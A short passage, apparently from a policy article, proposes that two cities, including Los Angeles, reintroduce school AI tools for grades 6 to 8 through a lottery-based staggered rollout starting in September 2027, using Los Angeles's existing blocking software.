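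Both cities will get another chance when the year ends, because they will have to decide whether and how to switch the tools back on. Starting with grades 6 to 8, they could do so at half the schools, chosen by lottery, in September 2027 and at the rest a year later. Los Angeles already controls which devices can reach an AI tool, so it could set this up with its blocking software.
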